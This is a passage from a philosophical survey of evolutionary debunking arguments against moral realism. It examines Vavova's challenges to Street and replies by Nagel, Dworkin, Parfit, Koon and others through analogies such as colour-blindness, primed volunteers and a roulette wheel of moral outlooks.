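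The survey uses a more careful principle than Good to get from Mistaken to scepticism. Under this principle, you must give up a belief if you have good reason to think it mistaken *and no better reason to think it isn't*. The addition seems right, since someone with worrying test results might also have measured the light coming off the wall with an instrument. Several realists could be read as claiming a better reason of this kind, and Vavova tests their replies by imagining a patient who makes the same replies to the optometrist.

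Thomas Nagel agrees with Street that moral realism is incompatible with the Darwinian account of moral judgement, but he is surer of realism, so he rejects the account. Vavova compares him to G. E. Moore, who answered scepticism about the external world by holding up his hands. Even if this reply works against a sceptic, a patient can't rebut a diagnosis of colour-blindness by pointing at something and naming its colour. Nagel's starting point is also less secure than Moore's. Most people are very sure that kicking puppies is wrong, but less sure that it would be wrong whatever anyone's attitudes were, which is the claim Nagel needs.

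Ronald Dworkin accepts the evolutionary explanation of our moral judgements and suggests that we count ourselves lucky that they are nevertheless true. He is like someone who admits to being colour-blind but believes he happened to get the colour of a particular wall right. That person would need an independent check, such as labelled colour cards, to justify his belief.

Vavova's later paper has a good test of this reply. Experimenters show volunteers a video and then some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and one volunteer becomes convinced that the therapy works. She then learns that half the videos contained subliminal cues that primed viewers to read the data that way. She can't reason that because pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been lucky enough to see a video without the cues. An experimenter can call herself lucky without making that mistake, because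 she has no evidence that anyone primed her.

Derek Parfit appeals to intrinsic credibility instead of luck. He thinks we have some reason to hold a belief if we find it credible in itself and what we find credible in this way is more likely to be true. This is like someone in the clinic example saying that he knows he is colour-blind but can sometimes just tell what colour something is. Vavova points out that the debunker needn't deny that people could respond to intrinsic credibility, because the debunker's claim is that evolution would have made certain beliefs seem credible even if they were false.

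Vavova concludes that these philosophers may have good answers to a different challenge, and that realists and debunkers have to some extent been talking past each other. I think this is right, but the comparison with the clinic makes the debunker's position look slightly stronger than it is. An optometrist can diagnose colour-blindness because she knows what colours are on her test cards. Nobody has an independent list of moral truths to check moral beliefs against, so the debunker's case in ethics depends almost entirely on Gap.

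### Probably false, or only unsupported?

The optometrist's report removes the support that the experience of green gave to the belief about the wall. To use invented numbers, suppose that a person initially thinks the wall is as likely to be green as not, and that an experience of green is 19 times likelier if the wall is green than if it isn't. If the wall then looks green to her, she should multiply her prior odds of 1 to 1 by 19, which gives odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. If she later learns that with her eyes the experience is equally likely either way, it no longer changes the odds, and her confidence should return to 50%.

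The optometrist has given her an undermining defeater, because at 50% confidence she should no longer believe that the wall is green but has no reason to believe that it isn't. Her confidence would fall below 50% only if her experience of green were more likely when the wall was some other colour than when it was green.

This causes trouble for Good as Vavova first stated it. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova uses "mistaken" to mean "false". On that reading, Good doesn't require the patient to give up her belief, because she has no good reason to think it false. The principle therefore doesn't cover the model case of a successful challenge. In a footnote, Vavova mentions an alternative on which people must give up a belief if they have good reason to think that their evidence doesn't support it. She calls this more controversial. Some epistemologists deny that evidence about the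 reliability of one's own judgement (higher-order evidence) should change one's view of the matter judged.

By 2021 Vavova had adopted the broader reading of "mistaken", which covers irrationality, overconfidence and incoherence as well as falsehood. This is fairer to debunkers, who mostly say that moral beliefs are unjustified rather than false. Hanson (2017), in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, observes that debunkers tend to conflate the two. Some of their arguments suggest that moral beliefs are unlikely to be true, while others suggest that they wouldn't amount to knowledge even if they were true.

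The broader reading brings Good closer to No Good, but they still differ. Even before the optometrist says anything, No Good requires the patient to justify the figure of 19 without relying on her eyes, whereas Good lets her keep the figure until somebody produces evidence that it is wrong. A debunker could therefore say that evolution is such evidence, because people would have the intuition that they should favour their children whether or not it was true. The debunker would have to show that the multiplier for such intuitions is close to 1, which raises the problem about Gap again.

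Defeat can also be partial. Suppose that sound eyes give an experience of green 95% of the time when the wall is green and 5% of the time when it isn't, while defective eyes give it half the time in either case. If the tests leave an even chance that the patient's eyes are defective, her confidence that the wall is green should fall to 72.5%. Vavova's later version of Good allows for this, since under it people should revise a belief only to the extent that they have reason to think themselves mistaken.

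The 50% figure depends on starting with two equally likely possibilities. With ten equally likely colours, the patient would fall back to 10%, and her belief would probably be false. Street's conclusion that most of our evaluative judgements are probably false seems to need a similar starting point, with an enormous number of possible value systems in place of the ten colours. If so, evolution removes the support for our values, but their very low probability comes from there being so many possible systems.

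### Two ambiguities

Matthew Bedke warns that calling a process "off-track" can mean either that someone has shown it to be unreliable or merely that the explanation of the resulting beliefs leaves out the facts those beliefs are about. Vavova thinks the debunker should claim that the process is unreliable, but debunkers often argue only that the explanation leaves out the moral facts, as Joyce does with his genealogy.

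Sinclair shows why this isn't enough. Suppose I judge that Jones's act of torture is wrong, and the full explanation of my judgement includes my evolved moral capacity and the unwanted agony the act causes, but not the act's wrongness. If the act is wrong because it causes that agony, my judgement can still be sensitive to the moral truth. Had the act not been wrong, it wouldn't have caused the agony, and I wouldn't have judged it wrong. Sinclair also points out that people are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise doesn't help explain why they believe it.

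The torture example assumes a moral truth, which may look like the mistake Street complained about. Sinclair replies that he uses the assumption only to show that unreliability doesn't follow from the debunker's premise. To show this, he needs only a possible case in which the premise is true and the judgement is still sensitive. He doesn't have to prove that moral beliefs are reliable, and he isn't using the assumption to do so.

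Hanson finds a different ambiguity in the claim that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs, and illustrates it with an example from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. If a school admits only children who can read at third-grade level to a certain class, the rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not how any particular child learned to. Similarly, selection explains why the world contains people with certain moral beliefs instead of people with others. Hanson argues that it doesn't explain how any individual came to hold them, so each person could have reached her beliefs in a respectable way.

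I think this reply proves less than Hanson hopes. Debunkers hold that people inherit dispositions that push them towards certain judgements, and these dispositions do operate in individuals. Hanson answers that the inherited disposition might be a genuine ability to discern moral facts, and that the evolutionary story does not rule this out. But then we need to explain why such an ability would have spread, which Street thought realists could not do. Hanson concedes that realists may owe an account of how people grasp moral facts, but denies that evolution adds to what they must explain.

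### Does the argument need realism?

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova largely agreed with Kahane that debunking arguments have force only against realists, and wrote that anti-realists needn't worry about where their values came from. Her 2021 paper drops Realism from the premises. In this version of the argument, a process that favours fitness over moral truth has influenced our moral beliefs. The influence was bad because, according to the premise Gap, the adaptive beliefs differ from the true ones. Beliefs that reflect a bad influence are likely to be mistaken.

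According to Vavova, the argument applies to anyone who has the ordinary thought that morality is about more than "spreading our seed", and anti-realists can share that thought. If she is right, debunkers can't straightforwardly use the argument to refute realism alone, and nobody can escape it simply by becoming an anti-realist. Sinclair goes at least as far, since he thinks a debunker needs to assume only that moral judgements are the sort of thing that can be justified. Even quasi-realists accept this, although they hold that moral judgements do not, at root, represent facts.

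Whether evolutionary debunking threatens an anti-realist depends on what she thinks determines moral truth. If she holds a view like Street's, selection may have left her with a suspicion of strangers that she would disown after making her attitudes coherent. Some of her adaptive beliefs are then false by her own standard, and learning where they came from gives her a reason to re-examine them. Vavova is right about this much. But evolution can't have made all her attitudes mistaken at once, because together they set the standard. An anti-realist who ties moral truth to the reactions of some ideal observer is more vulnerable, since that observer need not share the attitudes that evolution gave her. Kahane's claim therefore holds for views like Street's when the target is every evaluative belief at once, but not for anti-realism in general.

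## Vavova: why wider debunking arguments are weaker

Vavova argues that evidence supports a conclusion only against a background of other beliefs. For example, the sound of water on an office window is usually evidence of rain. But if the person inside believes that the gardener has a grudge against her and keeps aiming his hose at the window, the same sound is evidence that he is doing it again. Evidence that one has made a mistake also depends on background beliefs. A debunker asks people to set aside the beliefs she is challenging, so the more she challenges, the fewer they have left to judge whether she is right. The widest of the three targets Vavova considers is every evaluative belief.

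### All evaluative beliefs

Street has extended her argument to beliefs about what there is reason to believe, which are also evaluative. People who know that every tiger so far has eaten meat take this as a reason to believe that the next one will. Evolution can explain why, since tigers would have eaten ancestors who drew no such conclusions. In Street's view, selection favoured this way of thinking because it produced useful and mostly true beliefs about tigers, not because anyone had perceived an independent fact about reasons. A realist who thinks there are such facts should therefore doubt her beliefs about them as much as her beliefs about right and wrong.

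Vavova objects that the debunker offers people a reason to stop trusting their beliefs about reasons. To accept that reason, they have to rely on the principle Good and on the belief that evolution's influence is evidence of error, and both concern what there is reason to believe. If the debunker rules out such beliefs, she can't give people a reason to change their minds. If she allows them, people can also assume that past tigers are a guide to future ones, and conclude that evolution gave them a true belief about evidence.

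Street could answer that she doesn't accept the scepticism herself and claims only that realism leads to it. Vavova replies that Street would still have to show that it does, using reasons a realist could recognise.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, defends debunkers against this charge of self-undermining. Koon treats the evolutionary history of moral instincts as higher-order evidence. These instincts evolved mainly for purposes other than forming true moral beliefs. If moral realism is true, Koon argues, this is independent evidence that the instincts are unreliable, unless some other faculty can corroborate them, and none can. Koon then applies calibrationism, the view that good evidence of one's own unreliability removes the justification for the beliefs concerned. For example, someone who learns that a drug has impaired her mathematical reasoning should set her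 mathematical intuitions aside, though she may still use what she knows about drugs.

Koon then imagines a stronger drug. Eric has just formed opinions on several hard moral questions when he learns that he has taken a drug that imperceptibly distorts all normative reasoning, including reasoning about evidence. He suspends judgement on the moral questions, which seems sensible. A defender of the self-undermining objection would have to say that Eric can't trust the principle that led him to do this, so learning about the drug gives him no reason to give up his moral opinions. Koon finds this absurd, because doubting the principle too does nothing to restore the opinions Eric formed under the drug.

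This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a self-undermining argument changes nothing, but it is less useful for persuading a realist. Koon accepts that Eric ought to suspend judgement and that Eric can't rationally be confident that he ought to. Readers can see what Eric should do because they haven't taken the drug, whereas nobody can assess human evolution from outside it. Koon adds that most debunkers are not realists about epistemic reasons. Street, for example, thinks that these reasons depend on our attitudes, so she can use epistemic principles without contradicting herself. But that doesn't settle which principles a realist may still use once the argument applies to all of them.

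### All moral beliefs

A debunker who targets only morality can keep her epistemic principles, but she has to explain why the argument doesn't extend to other beliefs. Street presents the moral and epistemic cases as parallel. In a doctoral dissertation, Guzmán (2026) argues that selection also favours beliefs about mathematics, logic and what is possible for their usefulness and not their truth. Debunkers must then either defend a principled restriction or accept a self-defeating scepticism.

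Koon offers one way to restrict debunking to moral beliefs. Researchers broadly agree that moral instincts evolved to help people cooperate, but they know next to nothing about how epistemic norms arose. Koon does not want debunkers to depend on this difference, since later research might show that epistemic instincts also evolved for something other than grasping truths about reasons.

The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, which summarises another dissertation, proposes a different restriction, which is to ask in each domain whether we have independent reason to trust the faculty involved. Perception passes because it supports successful predictions and actions, while moral judgement, as realists understand it, has no similar support. But we rely on perception to check whether predictions succeed, so counting that success in its favour relaxes the independence requirement,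 and realists can ask for the same in ethics.

If some restriction works, the debunker faces the dilemma Vavova developed in 2021, which depends on whether people may make moral assumptions when they respond to the debunker.

If people defending their moral beliefs may assume some moral claims, they can give a third-factor reply, accepting that moral truth had no effect on selection but pointing to a third factor connected with both. For David Enoch, this factor is survival. Selection favours whatever promotes survival, so it leads creatures to believe that survival is good, and Enoch assumes that it is at least somewhat good. Knut Skarsaune relies similarly on the badness of pain. Erik Wielenberg assumes that creatures like us have rights, and holds that the mental capacities that allow us to believe this also give us those rights. On each account, the belief is true for a reason that also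 helps to explain why people hold it, so its truth isn't a coincidence.

Third-factor replies are compatible with Gap. Many adaptive beliefs may still be mistaken, but people would know that certain ones are true and could use those to correct other beliefs. For instance, someone who inherited a suspicion of outsiders but knows that pain is bad can notice that outsiders feel pain too.

McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, doubts that correction can achieve much, for much the same reason Street gave about reflection. McKay compares a moral thinker to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data, except that the scientist might be able to correct the data with knowledge from elsewhere.

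This is a serious problem for William FitzPatrick, McKay's target, and for anyone else who says that reflection is independent of evolution. It is less of a problem for Vavova. The scientist knows that his data are bad, but to know that our moral intuitions are probably bad, we would need to know that they diverge from the moral truth, and on this side of the dilemma we are allowed to think that some of them don't. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, attacks third-factor replies more directly, rejecting Andrew Moon's claim that they are valid under certain conditions.

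If moral assumptions are not allowed, as Street wants, people must be completely agnostic about what morality requires. Vavova argues that they can then no longer know that Gap is true. We accept Gap because of cases like racism, where a distrust that may once have been adaptive conflicts with our belief that racial discrimination is wrong. That is a moral belief, so people who are agnostic about morality can't rely on it.

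Vavova compares the position to being shown two sealed boxes and asked how likely it is that they contain the same sort of thing. You could start to work it out if you could ask whether the contents are fluffy, sharp or cold, but if you can't ask anything, you have no idea. Formal facts about morality, such as that it concerns right and wrong or doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, don't help, because you can't infer from them which acts are right.

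Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking’s Debunkers*, suggests that a debunker needn't know that Gap is true, since realists already believe it. She can suspend judgement about Gap and argue that anyone who accepts both Gap and realism faces a problem. On Katzke's account, Gap leads such a realist to distrust her moral beliefs, including the ones that supported Gap. Once she gives up Gap, she has no reason to distrust those beliefs, so she takes them back and the argument starts again.

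The circle is odd, but this realist also believes that pain is bad. An argument from her own commitments has to include that belief, and then she can give a third-factor reply. Katzke also suggests that the debunker accept Gap as an anti-realist truth. That would explain why Street believes Gap, but a realist would still want to know whether adaptive beliefs diverge from the independent truths she believes in.

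### Deontological judgements and biased hiring

The narrowest of Vavova's three targets is the deontological intuitions that Greene and Singer attack with the trolley cases. People who give up only these intuitions still have plenty of other moral beliefs to work with, so this argument should have the best chance of succeeding. But Vavova argues that its evolutionary premise either adds nothing to the argument or is too strong.

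The evolutionary premise adds nothing for someone who already thinks that it makes no moral difference whether one kills by pulling a lever or by pushing. She can tell without empirical evidence that people who judge the two cases differently are making a mistake, and she should be surer of this than of any theory about the Pleistocene. Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, credits Selim Berker with the related point that such arguments rest entirely on an intuition about which factors are morally relevant.

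Someone who isn't sure that the distinction is irrelevant needs the evolutionary explanation itself to count against deontological intuitions without counting against utilitarian ones. Vavova thinks it can't. She shares Kahane's worry that the argument would spread, and adds that there is no uncontroversial evolutionary explanation of human altruism.

"Idle" may be too harsh. Vavova says that confidence in the mistake is "already maxed out", but many people think that pushing a man uses him as a means in a way that diverting a trolley does not. They are less than certain, and a good explanation of their intuition could change their minds. Whether it should depends on how selective the explanation is.

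A debunking argument can succeed without explaining where a belief came from. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs, assigning the names at random. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with names typical of white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, and 6.45% of those with names typical of black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Applicants with typically white names therefore received about 50% more callbacks for equivalent CVs.

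A recruiter who reads this and then feels that Emily is better suited to a job than Lakisha has a reason to be less confident. She needs only the pattern and the belief that an applicant's name has no bearing on how well she would do the job. She doesn't need an evolutionary explanation for why people favour those who look like them, though there may be one. Almost everyone accepts the belief about names, whereas deontologists dispute that pushing is irrelevant.

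An evolutionary explanation could also undermine a belief if it were selective enough. In an earlier paper, Koon imagines the Transarcturians, aliens much like us who refuse to enter certain forested regions of their planet. When visitors ask why, they say the regions are forbidden but can give no further reason. The visitors work out that the regions once contained radioactive thorium, which has since decayed into lead, and that selection probably favoured an instinct to stay away because the radiation damaged reproductive cells. Once the Transarcturians learn this, it is hard to see how they could go on believing that the regions are forbidden.

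As Koon intends, the case shows that evolutionary history can undermine a belief. But the Transarcturians lose only one peculiar set of prohibitions and keep the rest of their ethics and science, so we can learn little from the case about whether they could lose all their moral beliefs in the same way.

### The Inverse Rule of Debunking

Vavova sums up the pattern in a rule of thumb: "The potential strength of a debunking argument is inversely proportional to its ambition." Strength means how much people would have to revise their beliefs, and ambition means how much the argument targets. Because the rule is only about potential strength, a narrow argument can still fail, as she thinks the one against deontology does.

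Vavova illustrates this with three people who disagree with you about abortion. Anne shares your other moral and political views. Beth disagrees with you about many of them. Clarisse is a psychopath who disagrees with you about every moral question. Anne's disagreement should worry you most, because you share much common ground with her, and you can use it to judge that she is sensible and that you may have made a mistake. You share no moral ground with Clarisse, so her disagreement gives you very little reason to think you are wrong.

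A debunking argument's ambition depends on whether it leaves us the beliefs we need to assess the evidence, not on how many beliefs it challenges. Someone who has memorised the phone book has thousands of beliefs that no moral debunker challenges, but none of them would help her judge whether she is wrong about morality. The beliefs she needs always include some about evidence and about when to change one's mind. If Vavova is right about Gap, they also include some about what is right or good. An argument against only a handful of beliefs could therefore be very ambitious, if everything else depended on them.

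The rule implies that evidence of a pervasive bad influence should worry us *less* than evidence of one confined to a few beliefs, which Vavova admits may seem counterintuitive. Eric's case shows why this is hard to accept, since a drug that distorted all his normative judgements would surely be at least as alarming as one that distorted only his views on promising. Vavova can correctly reply that Eric is less able to work out what has gone wrong when all his normative judgements are distorted. But a person can be in a worse position and also less able to tell, and under the rule only what he can tell matters.

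### Can we know that a belief carries no information?

The most natural objection to Vavova's dilemma is that people can recognise a hopeless method without knowing anything about its subject. Vavova imagines someone who knows nothing about American politics and tries to find out who the 19th president was by drawing a name from a hat containing the names of all 45 presidents. He has a 1 in 45 chance of drawing the right name, so he shouldn't trust the result, and he can see this without knowing any history.

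Vavova answers that he already knows the draw has no connection with the truth, because he knows that no magnetic force pulls his hand towards the right name and that the name he draws doesn't determine who was president. The debunker needs evolution to be like the hat, but to show this she would have to show that adaptive beliefs and true moral beliefs are unconnected, which requires knowing something about the true ones.

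Koon replies that the rule behind this answer is false. Under that rule, nobody can show that her own beliefs about a subject are unreliable without knowing or assuming something about the subject. Koon's simplest counterexample is a child, Madeleine, who hears the phrase "morphic resonance field" on television and asks her father whether she would be a reliable judge of where such fields are. He says no. She now has good reason to distrust any judgement she might make about them, though she has no idea what they are. This refutes the rule as worded, but it doesn't help the debunker much, because Madeleine trusts someone she takes to know about the subject, and on the second side of the dilemma nobody may claim to know about morality.

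Koon's roulette argument, which doesn't depend on an expert, uses a wheel on which each pocket stands for a different set of beliefs about some subject. The sets largely contradict one another, so most of them must contain many false beliefs, and a set chosen by a fair spin is probably unreliable, whatever the subject is. Koon thinks morality evolved in a similar way, because small changes in starting conditions could have produced very different moral instincts. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, yet chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated while bonobos are much more peaceful. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to the absence of gorillas south of the Congo River, which left the bonobos' ancestors with more food and less reason to fight.

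The argument is stronger than Vavova's reply to the hat example suggests. Suppose the wheel has ten pockets, and each holds a complete moral outlook that contradicts the others. On a fair spin, the chance of landing on the true outlook is at most 1 in 10, *whichever* outlook is true. This calculation requires neither a moral assumption nor the principle of indifference, because the probabilities come from the wheel.

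A loaded wheel, by contrast, might land on one pocket 90% of the time. Its chance of landing on the true moral outlook is then 90% if that pocket holds it and at most 10% if it doesn't. You can't tell which without knowing something about morality. So the roulette argument works only to the extent that evolution could easily have produced many different moral outlooks, which is a question for biologists.

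Koon concedes in a footnote that some moral instincts probably didn't depend on such accidents. Under almost any conditions, selection would favour treating one's own pain as bad and mothers' affection for their children. These instincts include the ones that third-factor replies rely on. A realist could therefore accept the roulette argument against many of her moral beliefs and still correct them by starting from the belief that pain is bad.

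To cast doubt on these instincts, Koon has to argue instead that they arose for a purpose unrelated to truth. In one example, aliens implant all our moral instincts to make us obedient. A critic might say that this discredits the instincts only if we assume that obedience to aliens isn't the highest good. Koon answers that we can suspend judgement instead, giving the idea that obedience is the highest good some chance of being true, but not much more than any other specific idea about morality. But that is a claim about how likely different moral views are before we consult our intuitions, and it isn't obvious how we would arrive at it.

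An example about a clock makes the difficulty clearer. In a passage that Katzke quotes, Derek Parfit imagines a despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the correct time. They would fail, but that wouldn't show that the clock was wrong. This point is fair but limited. Someone who opens the clock and finds no battery has an undermining defeater, because she can learn that the clock's reading is no guide to the time without knowing the correct time.

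A debunker can say the same about the intuition that pain is bad. If selection would have given us this intuition whether or not pain was bad, having it is no evidence that pain is bad. To say this, she must assume that moral facts had no influence on selection and are not identical to natural facts that did. Many realists accept both claims, and neither implies anything about which things are good. So it seems we can know that an intuition carries no information without assuming anything about what morality requires. The second side of Vavova's dilemma doesn't rule this out, because it is about whether we can know that our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

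The comparison with a stopped clock is limited, because we know the clock is uninformative from knowing that time passes while its hands stay still, whereas basic moral truths don't change. Most realists also think that if pain is bad, it could not have been otherwise. If it were always ten past four, a clock stuck at ten past four would always be right. So the debunker has to take "whether or not pain was bad" to describe possibilities we can't rule out, rather than ways the world might have been. She then has to say how confident we should be that pain is bad before we consult the intuition.

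Evolutionary biology can't settle how confident we should be that pain is bad once we set aside our intuition that it is. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that some basic moral claims are conceptual truths, so anyone who denied them would no longer be talking about morality. Vavova finds this plausible for the claim that pain is bad. If so, our confidence should stay high even without the intuition, whereas Street's infinitely many coherent value systems suggest that it should be very low. And if an intuition loses its force whenever selection would have produced it regardless of the truth, so must our sense that past tigers' eating meat is a reason to expect the next one to eat it. A debunker who argues this way would again need to explain why she may keep her beliefs about evidence.
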